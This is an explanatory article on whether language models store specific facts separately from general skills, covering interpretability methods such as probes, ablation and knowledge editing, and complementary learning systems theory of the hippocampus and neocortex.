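# Where neural networks store specific facts and general skills

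## How a transformer learns and where it can hold information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In training, it acquires many specific facts, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and general skills, such as doing arithmetic or working out what a computer program will output. Some of the facts are dangerous, such as details that would help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer system. If the network stored those facts separately from its general skills, a developer could remove them and keep the rest. If both depend on the same parts of the network, removing one damages the other. Researchers have studied this mostly in the transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. An influential theory in neuroscience gives some reason to expect a separation. It holds that the brain has one system that quickly stores particular experiences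 and another that slowly learns general structure.

### Learning by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after the prompt "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely continuation is "Charles", then "Darwin".

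The model gets from text to probabilities by arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers, its weights or parameters. Current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of them. The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

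new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent. In practice, developers use refinements of the rule that follow the same principle. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0004. Each update used 4,096 passages of up to 4,096 tokens, so training took roughly 420,000 updates.

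This procedure treats facts and skills the same way. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what prediction can teach include one sentence that ends with the value of the square root of 4 and another that ends with the name Virginia Woolf. The same rule applies to both, and it can adjust any weight in the network for either. So if facts and skills end up in different places, the cause must be the network's structure or what the network has to do to learn each kind of material.

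Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, usually to make the model follow instructions. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, a 2026 report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, the developers used about 100,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00001, a fortieth of Instella-MoE's peak. They computed the loss only on the response, so the model learned to produce answers but not instructions. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to feedback on its outputs (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). These stages change the weights that pretraining set, as do most methods for removing knowledge.

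### One prompt through the network

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and suppose that each word is one token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that in a large model can run to many thousands. From then on there is a running vector at each of the five positions, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A standard layer makes two additions, one from its attention part and one from its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them out, leaving aside a rescaling step, in a form equivalent to this:

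*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here *h* stands for the running vectors as they enter the layer. After the last layer, each vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The vector for "is" starts out with no information about France, so attention has to bring it in. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the query weights turn the vector at "is" into a query, and the key weights turn the vector at every position up to that point into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share its position gets, and the shares add up to 1. "France" might get 0.8. These query and key weights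 (QK) determine where the information comes from. The value and output weights (VO) determine what information the head moves. Each position's vector passes through them, and the head adds the results to the running vector at "is" in proportion to the shares. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two functions are separable. Training could change where a head gets information without changing what it moves, or the reverse.

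The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights to get a longer list, typically four times as long, sets the negative entries to zero (newer models use smoother variants), and multiplies by a second table to get back to the original length. At the position of "France", the layer might add the information that the capital is Paris, and many researchers think of MLP layers as a kind of lookup table for facts. MLP layers are also large. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-weight transformer for *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, with 15.7 million weights in the MLP layers and 4.2 million each in QK and VO.

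After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. If the earlier steps have worked, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

### Weights and context

That run didn't change any weights. Suppose the prompt had opened with a made-up news item saying that France had moved its capital to Lyon. A capable model would probably continue with "Lyon", because attention can carry that name forward from the earlier sentence. The information would have come from the context window, the text that a model can read while answering. According to course slides from Vassar College (2025), pretraining sets the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are the temporary numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

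A fact in the weights is available in every conversation, while a fact in the context window is available only as long as the text containing it remains there. Deleting a dangerous fact from the weights doesn't prevent the model from reading it in a document that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches, and screening the context doesn't remove the fact from the weights. The model computes the running vectors afresh for each new text, combining information from the weights and the context.

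### What "stored in" can mean

The claim that a model stores the capital of France in layer 15 could mean that someone can recover "Paris" from the activations at that layer, that the model fails to answer without the layer, or that the layer's weights hold the only copy of the fact. Destroying those weights would remove the fact for good only if the third meaning is true, but most of the published evidence concerns the first two.

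**Reading activations.** Researchers run the model on many prompts, record the running vector at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property of interest from that vector. High accuracy means the information is present. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may not use this information, which could be left over from earlier processing. High accuracy also doesn't show which layer's weights supplied the information, since a probe at layer 30 can pick up what layer 5 added. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by fitting patterns itself, so the standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

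Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from it. They took a probe for truthfulness on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the running vector into thousands of simpler components. They ranked the components by how much weight the probe gave them, and again by how strongly the model's True or False answer responded to them. The top 16 in each ranking shared two components. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the effect held up but may be smaller than the first figures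 suggest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects, where swapping activations in the middle layers changed the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

**Ablating** part of a network means deleting or zeroing it to see what the network can no longer do. This tests whether the model relies on that part, but it can mislead in both directions. For example, a part may look unimportant because another part takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to compensate. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found similar redundancy in how models recall facts. The researchers gave two 8-billion-parameter models prompts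 such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", let only a few chosen layers process the name, and filled in the other layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts, at least two different sets of layers were each enough to produce the right answer, so disabling one set need not remove the fact.

A part may also seem to store a fact when it only passes it along. Zeroing the attention heads that carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt would ruin the answer even if the fact were still intact in an MLP layer. In an extreme case of this problem, Peng and colleagues found that removing any one of the QK, VO or MLP groups from their small transformer destroyed both its memory and its skill, so they could not use ablation to work out which group did what.

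**Retraining after a reset.** The researchers therefore ran a different test, in which a transformer memorized sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern and so cannot be inferred. They then reset one group of weights to random values, retrained the whole network on a tenth of the sequences, and measured its recall of the other nine tenths. Any of these that the network could recall again must have survived in the weights that were not reset. Retraining must have repaired only the access to them, meaning the machinery that finds stored information and reads it out.

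With a light load of sequences, 42% of the untrained memory came back after resetting the QK weights, 35% after resetting the VO weights, and none after resetting the MLP layers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers were the main store and that attention mostly provided access to it. The lack of any recovery after the MLP reset is striking because, by their estimate, the QK weights alone had enough room for every sequence at that load.

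A memory's recovery is stronger evidence than its failure to recover, though. A memory that returns must have survived the reset somewhere, but one that doesn't return may also have survived if the retraining failed to reach it. At a heavier load, only 3 to 5% came back after the QK and VO resets, and the researchers attribute the drop to access being harder to repair. Resetting the MLP layers also erases nearly four times as many weights as resetting either attention group, which could itself make repair harder.

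The test has to work differently for a skill. A network can always relearn a procedure from new examples, so the test measures how quickly it does so. Peng and colleagues trained their transformer to search a graph, a set of points joined by links, by visiting the nearest points first. The network relearned this skill fastest after they reset the MLP layers and slowest after they reset all the attention weights, which suggests that most of the procedure was in attention. The result comes from one small network on artificial tasks, but the method separates storage from access, which probes and ablation do not.

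### Why the tests come apart

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and an ablation can disrupt a behavior by removing a part that only passes information along. Locating a fact also may not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a fact seemed to be stored with where they could best overwrite it. They located facts by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of the prompt until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to see where the answer returns. Across 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

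Part of the trouble may be that tracing gives unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. But a successful edit is also weak evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing only 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Editing heads picked out by a probe worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but editing randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

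The methods sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between causal tracing and two other measures, one of which is the ablation of MLP layers. All three measure where recall happens while the model runs. Their agreement is reassuring on that point, but it doesn't show whether the information would survive the loss of those layers or return with a little retraining.

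### What a benchmark score shows

Removing knowledge from a model can also damage its other abilities. Researchers usually check for this with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. If the score holds steady after a removal, the model can still answer a broad range of multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before.

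That measure is useful, but it can hide a large loss in a single subject. If every subject counted equally, a fall from 80% to pure guessing in one of them would lower the average by about one point. The subjects most likely to be damaged are those close to the removed material, and the test can be least reliable there. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of all the test's questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

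The MMLU score also mixes knowledge of facts, general skills and memory of the test itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs that 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions had leaked into training data. When the researchers reworded questions to refer to their subject only indirectly, the scores of six models fell by an average of 7 points, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. A model that had scored 88.0% on MMLU scored much lower on *MMLU-CF* (2024), a replacement test built to avoid such leaks. A right answer on MMLU may therefore come from reasoning, a stored fact about the world or a stored exam question.

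Low scores are also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer virology questions at random. The model would then score about 25% on four-option questions, the same as if it had lost the knowledge, even though every fact was still in its weights.

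## Complementary learning systems in the brain

Complementary learning systems theory assigns fast and slow learning to different parts of the brain. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a much smaller structure deep in each temporal lobe, stores individual experiences quickly. Studies of amnesia had already suggested a division of this kind, and the paper added a reason for it based on the behavior of small artificial neural networks.

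### Amnesia after hippocampal damage

The best-known patient in this literature is HM, whose surgeon removed most of the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. HM's IQ, vocabulary and general knowledge stayed normal. But according to McClelland's *Memory as a Constructive Process*, someone could talk with HM at length, leave the room for a minute or two, and return to find that he had no memory of them. He could still acquire skills. With practice he got better at tracing figures he saw only in a mirror, at about the same rate as healthy people, although he never remembered having done the task before.

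Other patients with hippocampal damage show a similar split, roughly between declarative and procedural memory. They are very poor at learning arbitrary word pairs and new facts, but after studying examples that follow a hidden grammar, they judge as well as healthy people whether new examples follow it.

HM also lost memories from before the operation, mainly recent ones. He didn't remember meeting his surgeon or agreeing to the surgery, but he could recall many events from earlier in his life. Better-controlled experiments in animals have found the same pattern. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with an electric shock, waited 1, 7, 14 or 28 days, and then damaged the hippocampus. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear when they returned to the place where they had been shocked. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear the rats showed.

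Rats without a hippocampus did better with an older memory than with a newer one. This should not have happened if the hippocampus and the neocortex each stored a copy at the start and the hippocampal copy simply faded faster. Something outside the hippocampus must therefore have built up after the memory first formed. Researchers call this build-up consolidation, and in some human patients it seems to take 15 years or more.

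If memories end up in the neocortex, it is unclear why the brain also needs a hippocampus, or why the transfer takes so long. McClelland and colleagues looked for the answer in artificial networks with only one learning system.

### How a network finds structure

They used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn about living things. Its input is a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its task is to switch on every correct completion, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". Between the input and output, a layer of eight units forms an internal code for the concept. Training cycles repeatedly through all the facts, and gradient descent changes the weights slightly after each one.

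The input doesn't indicate that an oak is more like a pine than a canary, and after 25 passes the network's code for "oak" was closer to the one for "canary" than to the one for "pine". After 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and after 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Training on concepts that share many correct answers moves the weights in the same direction, so those concepts end up with similar codes.

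Similar codes let the network generalize. The researchers added "sparrow" and trained the network only on what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this in with the old facts. The network then also produced the right answers about what sparrows have and can do, for the properties that robins and canaries share. Mixing new and old examples so that the weights settle on values that work for both is called interleaved learning.

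### Catastrophic interference

The same kind of network does badly when material arrives in blocks, as McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 with a standard memory experiment. A person learns pairs of words such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, people still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right, even though an extra input indicated which list each question referred to. They called this catastrophic interference, the loss of old knowledge when a network's shared weights change quickly to fit new material.

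Word lists are arbitrary, so McClelland and colleagues tested whether the problem also affects organized knowledge. They taught the network trained on living things that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one run they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts, and in the other they mixed those facts with everything the network had learned before. Both runs used the same learning rate.

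The network learned about penguins much faster when it saw nothing else, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about other birds got worse the most, while those about fish improved slightly because a fish can do everything a penguin can. When it saw penguins interleaved with other examples, the network learned more slowly but eventually got the penguin right, with only a hint of interference in its other knowledge.

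The difference arises because the network starts out with similar codes for penguins and robins, so a change that lowers the "fly" output for penguins also lowers it for robins. Training on a robin fact next produces an error on "fly" that pushes the weights back, while training on another penguin fact leaves the damage uncorrected. Over many rounds with both kinds of facts, the changes that last are those that reduce the error on both, and the penguin's code becomes distinct from those of other birds.

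These networks are tiny, and the penguin simulation did less damage than the word lists. The 1995 paper's main biological parallel was also weak, since it came from unpublished work by the neuroscientist M. M. Merzenich. In that work, highly repetitive movements made neurons in the sensory cortex lose their distinct responses, and practice on a mixture of exercises restored coordination. But the problem applies generally to networks that store many things in the same weights. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes it for vocabulary. If a network that recognizes spoken words had to learn one new word on its own, the rapid change would overwrite other words, yet people can quickly pick up some aspects of a new word.

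Several researchers had reduced interference by giving each item a code that overlaps less with the others. But Robert French had pointed out that reducing overlap also reduces generalization. What a network learns about robins helps it with sparrows only because the two share units. McClelland and colleagues concluded that the brain needs both kinds of code and keeps them in separate systems.

### Why small steps help

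They gave two reasons why a system that looks for general structure has to learn slowly. One is statistical. Suppose a weight is meant to track the average of some quantity, and each experience supplies one noisy observation of it. A simple learning rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + *ε* × (observation − old estimate)

Here *ε* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose the weight estimates the fraction of birds that can fly and is currently 0.9. After one encounter with a penguin, a learning rate of 1 would lower the estimate to 0, a rate of 0.1 to 0.81, and a rate of 0.01 to 0.891.

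With a small learning rate *ε*, the estimate becomes a running average in which an observation made *k* steps ago has a weight of *ε*(1 − *ε*)^*k*. If the observations are independent, the estimate eventually becomes as accurate as a plain average of (2 − *ε*)/*ε* of them, which is 1 observation at a rate of 1, 19 at 0.1 and 199 at 0.01. Detecting weak patterns requires averaging many observations. In one model of how cells in the visual system develop, Ralph Linsker needed about 8,000 input patterns to determine which way the weights should move.

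The other reason is that, in networks with several layers, gradient descent calculates each weight's slope as if the other weights stayed fixed. But all the weights change at once, so a large step can increase the error. Small steps let the training procedure recalculate the slopes before the old ones become misleading.

When learning is slow, the starting estimate keeps its influence for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the starting value still makes up 37% of the estimate after 100 observations. McClelland and colleagues suggested that the brain might reduce this problem by learning faster early in life and then slowing down, which is also the best way to estimate a simple average. Still, some things have to be learned from one experience. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of meeting a lion at a watering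 hole. An animal that needed dozens of such meetings to learn to stay away would be killed before it learned.

### How the hippocampus keeps experiences apart

The hippocampus also learns by changing connections, and its changes are large, so it should suffer from catastrophic interference too. According to the theory, it is protected by its sparse codes, in which only a small share of neurons is active at a time. Kumaran and colleagues put the share at about 0.5 to 1% in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus with the sparsest code, and about 2.5% in the next region, CA3. In the entorhinal cortex, which supplies their input, it is 7 to 10%. If two random patterns each use 1% of the neurons, on average only 1% of the neurons in one pattern also belong to the other.

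Similar experiences produce overlapping patterns of activity rather than random ones. Two visits to the same watering hole, for example, will activate many of the same neurons in the neocortex. The hippocampus therefore has to make its codes less alike than its inputs, a process called pattern separation. Kumaran and colleagues show how this could work with a small example. It has five input units, labelled A to E, and ten pair units, one for each possible pair of inputs. A pair unit becomes active only when both of its inputs are active.

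| | Active inputs | Active pair units |
|---|---|---|
| First experience | A, B, C | AB, AC, BC |
| Second experience | B, C, D | BC, BD, CD |
| Shared | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The overlap falls from 67% to 33%, and the share of active units falls from 60% to 30%. Units that respond to larger combinations separate the patterns more. If each of the ten units detected three inputs instead of two, the first experience would activate only ABC and the second only BCD, so the patterns would not overlap. The dentate gyrus seems well suited to separating patterns this way. In rodents, about 200,000 entorhinal neurons feed about a million cells there, and strong inhibition keeps a cell silent unless several of its inputs are active together.

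A separate code is useful only if the animal can retrieve it later. During an experience, connections among the active CA3 neurons get stronger. If some of those neurons become active again, they reactivate the rest, so seeing the watering hole can bring back the memory of the lion. This process, called pattern completion, works against pattern separation because it makes a new pattern more like an old one. In models of CA3, an input that closely resembles a stored memory retrieves it, while an input with little resemblance gets a new code.

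The hippocampus may store far less than a complete record. McClelland and colleagues assumed that it holds a compressed version, which connections back to the neocortex expand into the full pattern. Teyler and Discenna had gone further in 1986, suggesting that it stores only the addresses of material held in the neocortex. The two views are hard to tell apart because in both, the neocortex has to rebuild the memory. Amnesia after hippocampal damage is ambiguous in the same way as the results of ablation in transformers, because the memory could be gone or the brain could have lost its means of access.

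### Replay and the transfer to the neocortex

The hippocampus can store an experience and replay it, mixed with others, to the neocortex. Each replay changes the neocortex a little, so it learns the experience gradually. Wilson and McNaughton found signs of replay in sleeping rats. Hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. Replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so a single event can recur many times in one sleep. In later experiments, disrupting the bursts of activity in which replay occurs impaired consolidation in rats, so replay probably contributes to consolidation.

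The 1995 paper includes a simple model of the transfer. *H* is the strength of a memory in the hippocampus and *N* is its strength in the neocortex:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × e^(−*dt*)

daily change in *N* = *c* × *H* × (1 − *N*) − *f* × *N*

The hippocampal memory decays at rate *d*, and the neocortical memory decays at rate *f*. While the hippocampal memory lasts, replay strengthens the neocortical memory at a rate that depends on *c*. If the hippocampal memory fades before enough replay has taken place, little of it reaches the neocortex.

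McClelland and colleagues fitted this model to four experiments. The fitted decay rates imply that the hippocampal memory loses half its strength in about 3 days for rats that learned a food preference, 14 days for the rats in the shock experiment, 20 days for monkeys that learned to choose between objects, and nearly 2 years for people who remembered old television shows. The model fits reasonably well, but it has five adjustable numbers for each experiment, so the fit shows mainly that the account is possible. In their more detailed simulations, the researchers treated the hippocampus as a "black box" that supplied training examples, so they didn't show that a simulated hippocampus could supply them.

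Replay clearly helps artificial networks. Kumaran and colleagues describe a deep network that learned to play Atari games while storing its recent play and training on random samples of it. Without this stored experience, its performance fell to at most about 30% of the original level.

What the brain replays is less clear. The theory requires old knowledge to be mixed with new, but the old material could come from the hippocampus, from new encounters with familiar things, or from patterns that the neocortex generates itself. The brain also seems to replay important events more often. A child who knows many friendly dogs and meets one aggressive dog may replay that meeting often enough to change what the neocortex learns about dogs. Replay may also create new links between memories. In a simulation in *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*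 (Liu, Ranganath and O'Reilly, 2024), reactivating memories during sleep connected material from separate learning sessions.

### Where settled facts end up

The theory proposes that the neocortex can learn facts as well as skills, though it learns them gradually. McClelland and colleagues use the example of a person who sees Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a family party. At first, the person's memories of Armstrong's words and the details of the party both depend on the hippocampus. If the person encounters the words repeatedly in different settings, the neocortex gradually learns them. The person may forget the party, and would then know a general fact without remembering where it came from.

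The neocortex learns skills through the same small changes. These changes add up to knowledge of specific content when that content recurs, and to a skill when different examples of the same relationship recur, such as the relationship between spelling and sound. Specific knowledge and skills can also share connections. In "pint", the *i* has an unusual sound, but the other letters follow the normal rules. A network can learn such exceptions along with regular words and still pronounce made-up words about as well as college students do.

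Brain imaging of people who learned new words fits this account. *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems* reports that people used both the hippocampus and established language areas to name newly learned items. Faster naming went with more activity in the language areas and less in regions associated with memory for events. This suggests a gradual shift toward the language areas, although brain activity during recall doesn't by itself show where the brain stores a word.

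### Generalization in the hippocampus

In the original theory, generalization depends mainly on the neocortex, but people can make some new inferences within a single session. In one task, they see A paired with B and B paired with C, and then have to recognize that A and C are related. The hippocampus contributes to this inference. Under the original theory, it shouldn't be able to link A and C because it keeps every experience separate, and the neocortex should learn too slowly to link them within a session.

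Some researchers conclude that the hippocampus merges overlapping pairs, such as AB and BC, when it stores them. Kumaran and colleagues reply that it could store the pairs separately and connect them during the test. In their model, A activates the memory of AB and C activates the memory of BC. Both memories then activate B, which feeds back and strengthens them until all three items are active together. The model shows that storing the pairs separately is compatible with inferring a link between A and C, but they acknowledge that existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and the brain may do both.

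*Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures* (2015) found widespread pattern separation in the neocortex, where the theory predicts overlapping codes. The paper suggests that the overlap might take more time or experience to develop than the experiment allowed. If so, a short experiment can't do much to test the prediction.

### Fast learning of material that fits

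*Schemas and memory consolidation* (Tse et al., 2007) raised a more serious challenge by describing rats that seemed to consolidate new memories within two days. The researchers trained rats to find food in an arena, where the flavor the rats tasted at the start indicated the food's location. The rats needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavors and places, but then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each. They still needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but when the researchers removed it two days later, the rats remembered the pairs. Rats that had to learn new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them this quickly.

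In a follow-up, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, Tse and colleagues (2011) found that certain genes in part of the rats' prefrontal cortex became much more active during this kind of learning. Drugs that targeted the area could block both new learning and recall. Tse and colleagues argued that these results challenge the idea that the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly.

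In reply, McClelland returned to the network of living things, as Kumaran and colleagues describe. The penguin had contradicted what the network had learned about birds. This time McClelland also taught it about a new bird that could fly, like the others. The network learned this quickly and without damage to its other knowledge, while a bird that could swim but not fly again required slow, interleaved training. The learning rate was equally small in both cases, but the weights changed more for the bird that fitted the network's existing knowledge. This is probably because the network already had a code for birds that produced the right outputs, so it only had to connect the new name to that code.

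The rats may have benefited in a similar way. The new pairs were arbitrary facts, because the rats couldn't have worked out from the first six pairs where a seventh flavor would lead. But they already knew the arena and that each flavor led to a place in it, so they only had to learn which place went with each new flavor.

Kumaran and colleagues amended the theory to say that fast learning in the neocortex threatens existing knowledge only when the new material conflicts with that knowledge, and that the speed of neocortical learning depends on what has already been learned. The amended theory fits the rat results, but its prediction is less distinctive because it no longer describes neocortical learning as slow in general. The rat results also don't show that the neocortex can learn such pairs alone, since two days with an intact hippocampus leave time for a great deal of replay. Some studies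 reported that people with extensive hippocampal damage could quickly learn names for unfamiliar objects, but other researchers have had trouble repeating that result.

### Which memories should move

The original theory explains how memories can move to the neocortex but not why some seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, propose that moving every memory there would make the neocortex worse at generalizing. In their simulations, a "teacher" network represents the environment, a "notebook" stores experiences as the hippocampus does, and a "student" learns from the notebook as the neocortex does.

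When the teacher was perfectly predictable, more replay always improved the student's predictions. When the teacher's output contained some noise, replay improved them at first but then made them worse, because the student began to learn the noise in those 100 experiences. When the output was mostly noise, any replay could make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain stops consolidating when further consolidation would no longer improve predictions, leaving the rest in the notebook.

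Information can be predictable in this sense even if no one could work it out. Sun and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is arbitrary but completely reliable, so the neocortex should learn it. Their contrasting example is a girl at a lake who notices that her father's shirt is the same color as the strawberries. That coincidence won't help her predict anything, so it should stay in the hippocampus. On this view, the neocortex should store reliable facts as well as skills.

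The proposal could explain why hippocampal damage sometimes spares old memories and sometimes doesn't. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of most real experiences, so the proposal is difficult to check against past experiments. The brain might also use a rough substitute for predictability, such as how often something comes up. It would then consolidate misinformation that people hear repeatedly, whereas the theory predicts that it should favor a rare remark from a reliable source. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (2024) describes a model closer to this alternative, in which long-term memory changes only when a new experience matches something already in short-term memory, which favors whatever recurs consistently.

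According to multiple trace theory, the brain stores a new trace in the hippocampus each time it retrieves a memory, and the most detailed parts of the memory remain there permanently. In trace transformation theory, the details also stay in the hippocampus, while the neocortex acquires the gist. These theories can be compatible with the mechanism McClelland and colleagues proposed. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which slower connections gradually take over from faster ones, as in complementary learning systems theory. In this model, however, some transfers remain incomplete, leaving a memory dependent on the hippocampus for life.

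There is also evidence that recalling a consolidated memory can make it fragile again. McClelland says this would be a severe problem for the theory if it happened throughout the neocortex, but that several attempts to reproduce the effect failed and it may be limited to fairly recent memories. He also acknowledges that the theory has gaps and that not everyone accepts it. Rival theories differ from it mainly on memory for the details of particular events, and they also allow the neocortex to hold general knowledge that no longer depends on the hippocampus.

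## What counts as a fact and what counts as a skill

Whether facts and skills occupy different parts of a network depends on what the two words mean. Psychologists and machine learning researchers divide knowledge in at least four similar-sounding ways, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Complementary learning systems theory, for example, mainly concerns the division between memory for events and general knowledge, which isn't the same as the one between facts and skills.

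### Four ways to divide knowledge

Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as a birthday dinner, while semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what people usually do on birthdays. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction in 1972. His distinction comes closest to the one in complementary learning systems theory, but semantic memory includes isolated facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as well as general patterns, such as that most birds fly.

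Psychologists group episodic and semantic memory together as declarative memory, which people can bring to mind and describe. Procedural memory shows up only in performance, as when HM got better at mirror tracing without remembering the practice. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that patients with amnesia who practiced reading mirror-reversed words kept the skill for at least three months, although they were poor at recognizing the words they had read. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire used a task in which people learn to predict rain or sunshine from cards that give only unreliable clues. Patients with amnesia learned to predict normally but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but didn't learn to predict, so the explanation can't just be that predicting is easier than remembering. Parkinson's disease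 impairs the basal ganglia, so some human skills depend on regions outside the theory's two systems, the hippocampus and the neocortex.

Memorized and generalized solutions differ in how a network gets its answers. A network that adds small numbers correctly may have stored a table of sums or learned a rule for addition. Both work for the sums in the training data, but only the rule works for new ones.

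A further complication is that a language model can recite a text and still fail simple questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) describe this problem using made-up biographies. If each biography always appears in the same wording, a model can memorize it word for word and still fail almost every question about the person. When the wording varies, a little fine-tuning on questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" is enough for the model to answer such questions.

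| Distinction | Example | Is complementary learning systems theory about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic or semantic memory | Last year's birthday dinner, or what birthdays are | Yes, this is close to its main subject |
| Declarative or procedural memory | The words on a practice card, or the ability to read them in a mirror | Partly. It explains why amnesia affects new declarative memories, but its neocortex learns both facts and skills |
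| Memorized or generalized solution | A table of sums, or a rule for addition | Partly. It explains why separate codes suit one and overlapping codes the other, but its neocortex can also learn exceptions |
| Verbatim text or paraphrasable fact | Reciting a speech, or knowing what it was about | No. Applying the theory here takes an analogy |

The analogy with human memory would treat a passage that appears once in the training data as an episode, and a fact that appears in many wordings as semantic knowledge. McClelland and colleagues did not propose this analogy. Their theory also places well-established facts in the same slow-learning system as general structure, so it doesn't directly predict that a transformer will store the capital of France separately from its ability to add.

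### Facts, skills and derivable answers

A useful definition of a fact comes from a series of posts by Google DeepMind on how language models recall facts about athletes. In a pure memorization task, other examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Some athletes share general properties, such as the first name George, but these don't determine the answer. The researchers conclude that a network has no meaningful intermediate steps between the name and the answer. Explaining how it answers may then mean just writing out the table of names and answers.

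A fact is an association that a learner can't work out from its other knowledge and so has to store. A skill is a procedure that gives right answers on inputs the learner never saw in training. Neither definition covers an answer that the learner stores but could have worked out.

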